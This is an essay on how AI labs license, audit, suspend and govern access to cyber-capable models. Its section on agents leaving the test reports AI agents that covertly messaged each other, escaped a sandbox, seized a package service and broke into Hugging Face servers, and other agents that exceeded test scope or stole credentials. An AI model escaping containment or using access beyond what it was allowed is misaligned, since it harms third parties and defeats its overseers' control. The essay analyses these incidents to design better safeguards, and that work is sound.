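A lab can verify a lot about where a request comes from. OpenAI approves a particular workspace or API project and ties each API key to one project. Its list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber covers the machines that send requests to OpenAI, so it doesn't restrict which machines the licensee attacks.

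Labs mostly take the licensee's word that the work is authorized. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit authorization to test, and it treats work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that each test has advance approval. Its checklist for testing firms, which mostly attack other people's systems, has no such item, though the program's terms may cover approval. Neither company's help articles describe a check on individual targets.

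An address such as 10.0.0.5 exists inside many private networks, so it doesn't identify a server's owner. Names can mislead too. In July 2026 the testing company Irregular gave OpenAI models a fictional target whose name happened to match a real domain. According to OpenAI (2026), the test was supposed to have no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured it, and a model broke into the real website.

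Labs could check authorization more rigorously when the target is a public website. Companies that issue security certificates already ask applicants to prove control of a domain by publishing a code in its address records, and a lab could ask a tester's client to do the same. A forged permission letter would then not be enough. The check wouldn't stop an intruder who already controls the domain, and it wouldn't help with private addresses, for which the lab would have to contact the owner.

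### Anthropic's four kinds of use

Anthropic's rules on who may receive the results depend on whether the licensee is working for itself or for customers.

| Kind of use | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Work on the licensee's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug hunting | Included in every approved tier |
| Managed service | The licensee's staff run the model and give a customer finished work that they have reviewed | Open to applications; decision in about a week |
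| Constrained product | Customers use a defensive product but can't direct the model or see its raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access only; data retention required |
| Unconstrained product | Any other product for customers, including one that lets them prompt the model | Not yet available |

Each service or product needs its own approval. The licensee can seek it only after going through the ordinary application, and must name a security contact and an officer who signs off. Anthropic can remove a licensee that serves customers without approval.

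"Internal" describes who the work is for, so the target may belong to someone else. A bug hunter who attacks another company's website counts as an internal user if they work independently and follow the rules of that company's bug bounty. Permission of this kind is one of the easier ones to check, because companies often publish those rules along with a list of eligible systems.

A managed service puts a person between the model and the customer, which should stop the customer from quietly steering the model toward a crime. But the licensee's staff still see every exploit, and their review of the results is no safeguard if the licensee is working for a gang, as Conti's intermediary was.

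Constrained products can reach far more customers than a team of testers can, so it makes sense to limit these products to defensive work. Anthropic's condition that customers can't direct the model matters more than the product's label, because a "security assistant" with an open text box would give unvetted people much of the access the licensee had to qualify for.

### OpenAI's partner program

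In June 2026, OpenAI barred ordinary licensees from "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access" for outside customers. It also wanted them to reserve a whole organization or workspace for internal security work. The ban still applies, but a company can now usually separate the work by project instead. OpenAI doesn't count security services sold to others as internal use, so a penetration-testing firm can't rely on ordinary Daybreak approval for its client work.

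OpenAI directs such firms to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which it expanded in August. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, NCC Group, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the partners. According to OpenAI, a partner can either build the model into a product with limited workflows and "curated outputs", or have its trained staff operate the model and give customers the outcome. Either way, access to the model stays with the partner.

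These routes closely resemble Anthropic's constrained products and managed services, but differ most clearly in their published limits. Anthropic restricts products to Defense Access, while OpenAI offers its partners Blue or Red depending on the work and publishes no rule that keeps Red out of products. OpenAI also writes that its safeguards "can include" defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, which doesn't commit it to any of them for a particular job. A defined scope should be compulsory whenever a partner attacks a customer's systems.

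### Findings without the model

Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, gives customers results without letting them direct the model. It lists each flaw with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Users who open Claude Code to apply a fix get only the models their organization already has.

A list of flaws is useful to an attacker too. A thief could upload a company's stolen source code and get back its flaws, sorted by severity. Another model might then write the exploit. The suggested patch makes that easier because it shows where the flaw is.

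Anthropic says the tool scans "code you own", but its August announcement doesn't explain how it would check ownership. Checking that the user administers the repository would prove little, because anyone who copies code into a new repository administers the copy. Open-source software is harder still, because anyone may copy it and companies have good reasons to scan the projects they depend on, but a serious flaw in a popular project puts all its other users at risk.

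Anthropic could compare uploaded code with public projects and offer to send severe findings to the maintainers. It could also question a customer whose account scans private code from a dozen unrelated companies. A thief who scans one stolen repository would probably still go undetected.

### How export officials check on buyers

The US government has long checked what foreign buyers do with licensed goods. The Commerce Department conducts pre-license checks on a buyer before it approves a sale, and post-shipment verifications after the goods arrive. The department's inspector general calls both "end-use checks" (Commerce OIG, 2026).

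The State Department runs a similar program, called Blue Lantern, for defense goods. In fiscal 2022 it started 305 checks in more than 60 countries and closed 226, and 67 of the closed checks (30%) were unfavorable, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. The unfavorable share was more than a third in fiscal 2024 and less than a third in 2025, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

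That doesn't mean buyers diverted 30% of American weapons. Officials tend to pick cases that already look risky, and a check can be unfavorable because the buyer didn't answer or details in the application didn't match. Still, nearly a third of these checks turned up a problem, so the paperwork alone wasn't enough.

The larger weakness is that few exports are checked. A June 2026 audit found that Commerce's officers verify less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG 2026). *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that staffing gaps and limited training had hampered the department's monitoring of firearms exports.

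Inspectors also need access to the country. Russia's invasion forced the State Department to suspend routine Blue Lantern checks in Ukraine in 2022 and consult the Ukrainian embassy in Washington instead. Some governments refuse to allow checks, and in October 2022 BIS adopted a policy for those cases. If a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would move to put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to get. If the check was still blocked after another 60 days, BIS would move to put the buyer on the much stricter Entity List. The policy is hard on an honest company whose government won't cooperate, but without it, a government's refusal would protect dishonest companies.

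### What an audit of a licensee could inspect

An AI lab already does something like a pre-license check when it vets an applicant. The equivalent of a later visit would be an audit of finished jobs. For each job in a sample, an auditor could inspect:

- **The permission.** The auditor reads the contract and contacts the client through a phone number they found themselves.
- **The targets.** They compare the addresses in the session records with the ones the client approved, and check the dates.
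- **The people.** They check that everyone who used the model was on the approved team.
- **The results.** They find out who received the report and any exploits, and whether copies remain on the firm's machines.

A larger sample makes an audit much more likely to include unauthorized tests. Suppose a firm runs 200 tests a year and five of them are unauthorized. An auditor who picks 1% of the tests at random has about a 5% chance of picking at least one of the five. With a 10% sample, the chance is about 41%. A lab could do better by also choosing tests that look odd, such as one with no named client.

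Penetration testers usually promise their clients confidentiality, so a firm should write the possibility of an audit into its contracts before it starts work. An audit covers only what the lab or the firm recorded, so it would probably miss an attack by a tester who saved an exploit and used it months later from a home computer.

### Honest users whose agents leave the test

Permission from a system's owner doesn't help much if an AI agent attacks someone else's system. This happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's own staff were running models they were authorized to use.

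OpenAI was running ExploitGym with the usual cyber safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet, and they could install software only through an internal service that stored copies of public packages. Some of them tried to solve the test by looking for the answers elsewhere.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents started using the package service to leave each other messages. By May 26, some had reached the internet through it. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The service crashed on July 4, and OpenAI found that agents had taken it over. The company fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7.

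The agents were back on the internet the next day. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, found login credentials that its users had exposed publicly, and broke into its production systems between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

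Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, a day after an internal alert and more than three weeks after the June alert.

OpenAI points out that these weren't normal conditions, and says the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold in the ordinary ChatGPT setup. That is reassuring about ordinary customers, but a security team that runs a relaxed model in its own agent software won't necessarily get the same protection.

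Other testers have had similar trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents a list of the networks they could attack and let them use the internet to download tools, but it didn't explain what else they could do online. It identified 19 cases in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which reused another agent's exposed login token in one case. The institute discovered the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. At Xbow, a company that sells penetration testing by AI agents, staff once forgot to switch on the guardrails for a lab test. The agent stole credentials and used them to map the target's Slack workspace, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

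Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests high-risk actions. OpenAI also has an auto-review mode, which examines an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In August OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to use this mode in Codex but did not require it. OpenAI should require it for Daybreak Red.

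Some security experts want to go further. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Harpreet Sidhu of Accenture says testers need a "true air gap", meaning no connection to outside systems. A lab can do that with models on its own hardware, but most licensees can't, because they use a hosted model over the internet and their targets are often live networks. They need a barrier that allows only a few tightly limited connections and that the agent can't change.

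### A hospital test, from contract to deletion

Suppose a testing firm agrees to examine a hospital's network over two weeks. To use Claude, the firm needs Red Team Access and a separate approval for its managed service. Healthcare rules would add further requirements.

The hospital's head of technology signs a permission letter. The lab, or an auditor working for it, phones the hospital's main number to confirm the letter, and the hospital publishes a code on its domain. But the hospital rents its patient-record system from a software company, which owns the servers. Unless that company also agrees in writing, the system is removed from the list of authorized systems.

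The final target list gives the addresses of 40 servers and 300 office computers. It leaves out anything connected to a patient, such as infusion pumps. It also lets the agent log in to a listed machine, but not shut down a service or alter a record. The agent may read public documentation online, but it may not open accounts or use passwords it finds there.

The firm runs the agent on a separate machine behind a firewall that allows connections only to the listed addresses, the model, and a few documentation sites. Staff install the tools beforehand because OpenAI's agents got out through a package service. Staff also try to break out themselves before the test begins. The firewall permissions and the agent's logins expire automatically after 14 days.

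On the fourth day, the agent finds a password that works on a drug supplier's server. A criminal would certainly use it, but the hospital can't give permission on the supplier's behalf. The firewall blocks the connection and alerts a tester, who phones the hospital. The hospital can then warn the supplier or ask for its consent.

The firm keeps this client's work in its own project and records the time, target and command for each action, along with the name of the tester in charge. An auditor can later compare that record with the target list. If a real intruder attacks during the test, the hospital's defenders can also use the record to work out which activity belongs to the firm.

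At the end, the testers check the findings and write a report that explains each flaw and its fix. The hospital may also want the exploits, to confirm that the patches work. Anthropic lets managed-service customers receive finished work but not raw output, and its help article doesn't specify whether a tidied-up exploit counts as finished. It is safer for the firm to rerun the exploits itself after the hospital installs the patches.

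The firm then deletes the exploits, passwords and any copied data, and keeps the report and the record of actions. It can't promise the hospital that every copy is gone. The lab or its cloud partner normally keeps the sessions for a time, so the contract should state the retention periods. An auditor who searches the firm's machines might find an exploit somebody forgot to delete, but is much less likely to find one a tester copied to a personal drive.

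## When should access be suspended or revoked, and by what procedure?

Suppose an auditor of the hospital test finds that one tester saved an exploit to a personal drive. The lab could remove that tester's access, or it could cut off the whole firm, which would also stop the firm's work for every other client. The lab should withdraw only as much of the license as it must to address the risk. If the danger is immediate, it should do so before it finishes investigating.

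### What a lab can take back

The lab or the licensee can switch off several parts of a license separately:

- **A person.** The licensee's administrator removes them from the approved workspace or role.
- **A credential.** The licensee cancels a stolen key and issues a new one.
- **A workspace or project.** Work elsewhere in the organization continues.
- **A tier.** A firm that drops from Red Team Access to Defense Access can still analyze malware but can't build exploits.
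- **The whole organization.** Every relaxed setting goes back to normal.

Users who lose relaxed access usually keep the ordinary product. OpenAI, for example, tells Daybreak users that they would keep their ChatGPT account and existing chats. That is reasonable when a user has only missed a requirement. If the lab has confirmed a crime, it should close the user's ordinary accounts too.

A licensee that loses access keeps any exploits, reports and knowledge it already has. But if the lab kept records of the licensee's sessions, it can look up which flaws the licensee found and warn the software's makers so that they can fix them. Without these records, the lab may not know whom to warn.

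### Detecting, deciding and cutting off

The exposure period runs from the first misuse until access ends:

exposure = time to detect + time to decide + time to cut off

Cutting off one user is usually the quickest step. At OpenAI, changes to a user's role take effect in about 10 minutes, and changes to an API project take up to 15. Detection can take far longer. The unapproved group had access to Mythos Preview for at least two weeks.

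Suppose a lab needs 14 days to detect misuse, two days to decide and 15 minutes to cut off the account.

| Who misuses the access | What happens to the credential | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a copied API key | It expires after seven days | 7 days |
| A thief with a copied short-lived token | It expires after 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| An approved employee | The system issues a new one each time | 16 days and 15 minutes |

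Expiry helps against credential theft because a copied credential eventually stops working, even if nobody has noticed the theft. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes tokens that expire in minutes. Expiry doesn't stop an employee who misuses their access, because they are entitled to new tokens, or a thief who controls the machine that requests them.

A credential's lifetime can also affect how long it takes to cut off access. In another Anthropic product, Anthropic can't revoke identity tokens early, but they last only 10 minutes, so the delay hardly matters. It would matter if the tokens lasted a whole day.

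In this example, detecting the employee in half the time would save seven days, while an instant cut-off would save 15 minutes. Most labs would gain more from better monitoring and faster decisions than from a faster cut-off.

### What the current terms allow

Anthropic has described its power to withdraw access in three ways since September 2026. In an approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), it reserved the right to revoke or narrow access if a licensee's activity fell outside the approved uses. The first October article said only that Anthropic "may review, narrow, or withdraw a grant". The current article ties withdrawal to policy violations but leaves the decision to Anthropic's discretion. None promises notice, reasons or a deadline.

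Anthropic's general commercial terms allow it to suspend any or all of its services if it reasonably believes those services are at risk, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

Some suspensions happen automatically. On Anthropic's developer platform, exceeding the user cap suspends every workspace, and administrators count toward the cap. Appointing one more administrator could therefore cut off a whole team during an incident. The platform could enforce the cap just as well by refusing to add the extra user.

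OpenAI withdraws an individual's access if the account no longer has the required security settings or an eligible paid plan. In the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user describes losing access on July 7, 2026, because a plan had lapsed. The user bought an eligible plan and tried several times to verify again, but was neither approved nor clearly refused. A lapsed subscription isn't evidence of misuse, so access should return once the user has paid.

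### How the rules on appeals changed

| Help article | Appeal | Another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A form for wrongly declined applications and wrongly blocked work | No rule given |
| Anthropic, early October | None mentioned | No rule given |
| Anthropic, current | None mentioned | Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not available | Not available, except to users removed by OpenAI's own error |
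| OpenAI, current | None mentioned | Only if the verification process offers one |

In July, Anthropic wrote that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It presumably still makes such mistakes, but its current article suggests only that declined applicants apply again. Reapplying helps applicants who have better documents to send, but not those who were declined despite sending the right ones.

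The article lists the seven-day wait before reapplying under the heading for applicants who weren't approved, and it doesn't specify whether the wait also applies to a licensee removed for misuse. If it does, a criminal could reapply a week after being removed. Anthropic should set a much longer wait after confirmed misuse.

OpenAI does offer its ordinary customers an appeal, through a form for people who think it deactivated their account by mistake.

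An October case shows why ordinary customers need a way to appeal. According to 新智元's Chinese-language report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), OpenAI deactivated a security researcher's account on October 23 for "cyber abuse". The researcher, who had about $500 of credit in the account, had been reverse engineering the software on a Samsung television they owned. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. Puri (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, reports that OpenAI called its blocks on such work accidental.

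The case had drawn wide attention online by the time the account was restored, and it's unclear whether an appeal or the publicity was the reason. A researcher with fewer followers might have waited longer.

### The Daybreak Blue error

On August 19, 2026, approved individuals began reporting that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several said they had received no warning. One had completed verification on August 11 and lost access eight days later.

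OpenAI posted a notice attributing the loss of access to a technical issue and told affected users to verify again, but some couldn't. One user reported three failed attempts, after which they couldn't start another. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes another user who had used their access for more than a month before losing it. Support told this user to reapply, and the new check found them ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

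OpenAI's help page at the time ruled out retries and appeals in general, though it let users affected by the error reapply.

OpenAI has not published how many users were affected, and its forum notice mentions only "a limited set of users". Counting the complaints would not give the number either, because people whose second attempt worked had little reason to post.

OpenAI didn't explain the fault, so a rejected user can't tell whether the faulty process had approved people who should have failed or lost the records of people who passed. Some of the later rejections may have been correct in the first case, but the rejections were wrong in the second.

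OpenAI could have let these users keep their access while it repeated the checks, and suspended only accounts that looked dangerous. It could also have a person review each failed recheck. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user asked OpenAI only to confirm that its system had recorded the result correctly. This check takes much less work than judging an application again, and it doesn't reveal how the screening works.

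### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The largest withdrawal so far followed the Commerce Department's order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, and it took effect immediately. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

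Suspending access to Fable 5 took a few hours. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent the model a message about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other users may have lost access at different times.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts more harmless coding work. General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

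The reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also took away Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards that vetted defenders already had. Their vetting did not exempt them from the order.

A lab can withdraw access selectively only by using facts it has already recorded. If Anthropic had known each user's nationality, it could have let some of them keep access. Collecting this information from hundreds of millions of people would be intrusive, but a lab could reasonably record the nationality and location of each approved user in its highest tiers.

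### When should a lab suspend first?

A lab should suspend a licensee before a review if the expected harm this prevents is greater than the expected harm it causes. Let *p* be the chance that the licensee is malicious, *H* the harm a malicious licensee would do during the review, and *C* the harm done by interrupting an honest one. The condition is then *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

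If *H* is 20 times *C*, the lab should suspend any licensee with more than about a 4.8% chance of being malicious. In the earlier monitoring example, two of the 52 accounts with three or more flags were malicious (3.8%), so suspending all 52 would do more harm than good. After the lab set aside the accounts whose work fitted their tier, two of the remaining seven were malicious (29%), so it should suspend all seven while it investigates.

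A smaller penalty lowers the threshold. If moving a firm down a tier hurts an honest firm a quarter as much and prevents the same harm, the threshold falls to about 1.2%, and the lab could justify moving all 52 down. A quarter is probably too low for a penetration-testing firm, which would lose most of its work without Red Team Access.

The numbers are invented, but the comparison helps to match the response to the evidence:

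| Problem | First response | When access returns |
|---|---|---|
| Too many users, or a lapsed plan | Warn the licensee and refuse new users | As soon as the licensee fixes it |
| A stolen credential | Cancel it and suspend that user | Once the licensee has secured the account |
| Doubt about permission for one test | Suspend that project and ask for the client's permission | When the lab has confirmed it |
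| Strong signs of an attack by the organization | Suspend every relaxed tier | Only after a review clears it |

Graduated penalties, which start with a warning, work well for careless licensees because they can correct their mistakes. But a warning also gives criminals time to save their exploits, so a lab should warn first only when it suspects carelessness.

### Should approvals expire?

Neither company's current help article gives an end date for an approval. A yearly renewal would catch teams that have changed owners or no longer need the access, without accusing anyone. The lab could also ask again for evidence it had accepted on trust.

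Renewal is too slow to do much against misuse. If a licensee starts misusing the model at a random point in a one-year term and nobody notices, the next renewal is six months away on average. And a front company that passed the first review may well pass the second.

An honest team's access shouldn't expire just because the lab has a backlog. If the team applies for renewal on time, its existing approval should continue until the lab decides.

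### Telling other labs

A licensee that loses access at one lab can apply to another, which may know nothing about the misuse. The two companies' help articles don't describe any way of telling other labs about revocations. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant patterns of misuse. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, but such a scale wouldn't identify licensees that misuse their access.

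Labs should tell each other about confirmed revocations, giving the licensee's registration number, the kind of misuse, the date and whether the licensee disputes the finding. They shouldn't normally share suspicions, because if the lab in the example sent out all 52 flagged names, 50 honest firms would fall under suspicion everywhere they applied. If an attack is in progress, a lab could send a warning sooner, marked as unconfirmed, that lapses after a week unless the lab confirms it.

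A lab that receives a notice should review the licensee and make its own decision. Otherwise one lab's mistake would shut an honest firm out of every program. If the first lab reverses its decision, it should tell everyone it notified.

### A defender cut off during an attack

A hospital's security team might lose its access while fighting ransomware, perhaps because the malware it was studying set off an alarm. Waiting a day to get access back could then do far more damage than usual. But a lab can't exempt everyone who reports an emergency from suspension, since a criminal could report one too.

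The lab can prepare for this by recording an emergency contact at the licensee during the application stage. When the team asks for help, a reviewer phones that contact and, if the account is credible, restores Defense Access within an hour or two. Defense Access covers incident response, so exploit building can stay off until the full review. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and licensees need a similar service.

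Defenders should also plan for losing access. An individual Daybreak user who has lost every sign-in method must wait 48 hours to complete account recovery, even with a valid recovery key, so a spare security key is useful. If the whole service goes down, approval from a second lab or a contract with an incident-response firm that has its own access would help. During the June shutdown, Anthropic's other models kept working, and Willison got an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

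### Discretion, reasons and appeal

The main arguments for leaving the decision to the lab are speed and secrecy. A malicious licensee can do a lot of damage in a day, while a formal hearing like those drug registrants get can take many months. A detailed explanation of the decision may also teach an attacker how to avoid detection next time. The lab can't force a licensee to hand over evidence, so it sometimes has to act on suspicion.

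The case for giving licensees reasons and an appeal is that labs make mistakes and often lack the evidence to see them. A session that looks like a break-in may be an authorized test, and the licensee has the contract that would prove it. A business also can't safely rely on a tool for its security work if it may lose access without explanation.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes a similar argument about a directive Anthropic itself received. It objects that the government's letter gave no specific details, and calls for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A private contract doesn't need all the protections of a law, since the customer can try another supplier. But few suppliers offer models this capable, and Anthropic's own terms don't promise to give licensees reasons for losing access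 either.

The arguments for discretion are strongest in the first hours and weaken after that. Once access is off, a review costs the lab some staff time but no longer leaves a possible attacker with the model. A workable procedure would be:

1. The lab suspends the smallest part of the license that stops the suspected misuse.
2. Within a day, it tells the licensee what kind of problem it suspects, such as a stolen account or an unauthorized target, without revealing how it noticed. It may delay this if the notice would endanger a victim or a police investigation.
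3. The licensee sends its evidence, such as the client's permission and the target list.
4. Someone who didn't make the first decision reviews the case within three working days, or within hours if the licensee is under attack.
5. The lab restores, narrows or revokes the access and gives its reasons in general terms. If it misses the deadline, access returns unless a senior manager approves an extension in writing.
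6. After confirmed misuse, the licensee can't reapply for two years.

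## Who should decide, and which defenders are left out?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide who may use their safety-relaxed models, and the US government increasingly influences those decisions. Large American organizations got the strongest models first, while small utilities, volunteer programmers and foreign agencies have had a harder time getting access.

### What the US government does now

Anthropic spent several weeks consulting the government and others before expanding Project Glasswing in June 2026. The government also helps review every application for Specialized Access, the highest tier, but Anthropic's published rules mention no such review for the two lower tiers. Anthropic doesn't name the agency or specify whether it can veto an applicant, so a firm that waits three months can't tell who is causing the delay. In October Anthropic wrote that it was working with the government to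 make more organizations eligible, both at home and abroad, which suggests that officials also influence the eligibility rules.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a broader arrangement for new models. It has three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking ability.
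2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. A&O Shearman, another law firm, notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing partners.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. Fortune (2026) reported that the list of trusted partners was also unknown to the public and much of the industry. A security firm that wants to become a trusted partner can't find out what it has to show to qualify.

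The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on June 5. It directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to make the best models available to their staff "without delay". It sets no rule on access for private defenders. One clause offers AI companies help with "personnel vetting" to protect their technology. That could help a company check contractors like the one whose credentials were reportedly used to access Mythos Preview, but the clause doesn't provide for checks on customers.

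The memorandum could also weaken a lab's power to revoke access. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or block an AI system that national security staff depend on. Anthropic reserves the right to cut off licensees in its access program who violate its policies. A military team could therefore be much better protected against a sudden cutoff than a hospital.

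### What is compulsory?

The June 2 order is voluntary for AI developers. Its section on frontier models states that it doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement under export law. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

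The two documents don't strictly conflict, because the disclaimer covers only one section of the order and doesn't affect other laws, but that may not reassure a lab planning a release.

On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licensing requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the organizations named in an annex to the letter and their foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions. According to The State of AI, Lutnick could change the list and reinstate the requirement at any time. The government was therefore choosing individual licensees until the controls ended on June 30.

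| Arrangement | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Giving the government early access to a new model | Voluntary |
| Choosing trusted partners with the government | Voluntary |
| Government review for Specialized Access | A condition of Anthropic's program; the June order doesn't require it |
| June 2026 limits on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding on Anthropic until the department lifted them |
| The June 5 memorandum | Binding on federal agencies; affects companies through their contracts |

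A lab may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. The export order had the same effect as a withdrawal. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners first, reportedly at the government's request.

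### Four possible authorities

Each lab could keep deciding who gets access, or share the decision with the government, as Anthropic does for its top tier. A public regulator could decide instead, or an independent body could approve applicants for several labs. Neither such a regulator nor such a body seems to exist yet for cyber models.

| Authority | Information | Speed | Accountability | Conflicts of interest | Reach across borders |
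|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab alone | Can see use of its own model, but not of others | Days to weeks | Weak; the lab reviews its own decisions | Earns money from licensees and may compete with them | Wide, if its government allows it |
| Lab with government review | Adds intelligence about applicants | Slower, with no deadline at present | Weak; the applicant can't tell who decided | Adds the government's own interests | Depends on one country's foreign policy |
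| Public regulator | Can demand documents, but needs the lab's records to see use | Often months | Strong, with published rules and courts | Political pressure and lobbying | Mostly stops at the border |
| Independent body | Good on applicants, poor on use | Slow the first time, then fast | Depends on its rules | Depends on who pays it | Potentially wide |

A lab can monitor its licensees better than anyone else, and it can act within minutes. But it earns money by approving them, and some applicants are its competitors. For example, Anthropic sells a code scanner, and a company with a rival scanner might apply for a license. If Anthropic refused, the company would have no one outside Anthropic to complain to.

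The government may know things about an applicant that a lab couldn't find out. Albergotti and Smith report that US officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A lab can look up who owns such a company, but it doesn't have the intelligence sources to check whom the company works with.

The government also has its own interests. In April its agencies wanted Mythos Preview for themselves, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported. The Defense Department was then feuding bitterly with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the company's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use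 Mythos in operations against adversaries. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may rely on flaws that foreign defenders would fix if they found them. There is no public evidence that this interest has influenced a decision about access, but secret criteria would make such influence very hard to detect.

A public regulator would have to publish its rules and defend its refusals. Anthropic says it wants rules "codified in strong regulation" that apply equally to all developers of frontier models. Such rules would give defenders more certainty, but they would also suit a large company, which can afford compliance more easily than a small rival can. A regulator could also be too slow. The DEA kept applicants to grow cannabis waiting for years, and a model can be out of date much sooner than that.

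An independent body would save honest firms from proving the same things to every lab. It would also stop criminals from trying one lab after another. Suppose five labs each miss 10% of malicious applicants and wrongly reject 5% of honest ones, and their mistakes are independent. A malicious applicant who tries all five then has about a 41% chance of being approved by at least one, and an honest firm that applies to all five has about a 23% chance of being rejected by at least one.

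| Applicant applies to all five labs | Each lab decides alone | One body decides for all |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicant gets at least one model | 41% | 10% |
| Honest applicant gets no model | About 1 in 3 million | 5% |

The shared body is much better at keeping criminals out, which matters because a criminal may need only one model. But the honest firms it rejects cannot apply elsewhere, so it would need a proper appeals process. Real labs look at similar evidence and would make some of the same mistakes, so the actual difference would be smaller in both rows.

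I think an independent body should check who applicants are, what they do and how they protect their accounts. Each lab would then set each applicant's access tier, monitor use and suspend access when necessary. The government would have a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, to object to an applicant for the top tier on one of a few published grounds. If it missed the deadline, the lab would decide. A law would set minimum standards and guarantee an appeal to someone outside the lab.

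The independent body could start small by building on CREST accreditation and FIRST membership, which Anthropic already accepts as evidence of real security work. Both organizations could extend their checks to account security. The labs should fund the body but have no vote on individual cases. If applicants paid the fees instead, the body would have a financial reason to approve them, as labs do now.

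### Three approaches to access

Whoever decides also needs a way to choose which defenders come first. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access", which means arranging access to AI hacking ability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. It described three approaches, each suited to a different level of risk:

- **Promote access.** For lower-risk models, the developer makes the model widely available, possibly with open weights, and encourages important defenders to use it.
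- **Manage access.** For riskier models, the developer checks users' identities and controls which capabilities each one gets. It gives priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous models, the developer admits only a few strictly vetted defenders and monitors them continuously. In the extreme case only the developer and governments have access.

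Developers mix these approaches, as the Institute expected. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue are forms of managed access, while Specialized Access is much closer to denial by default.

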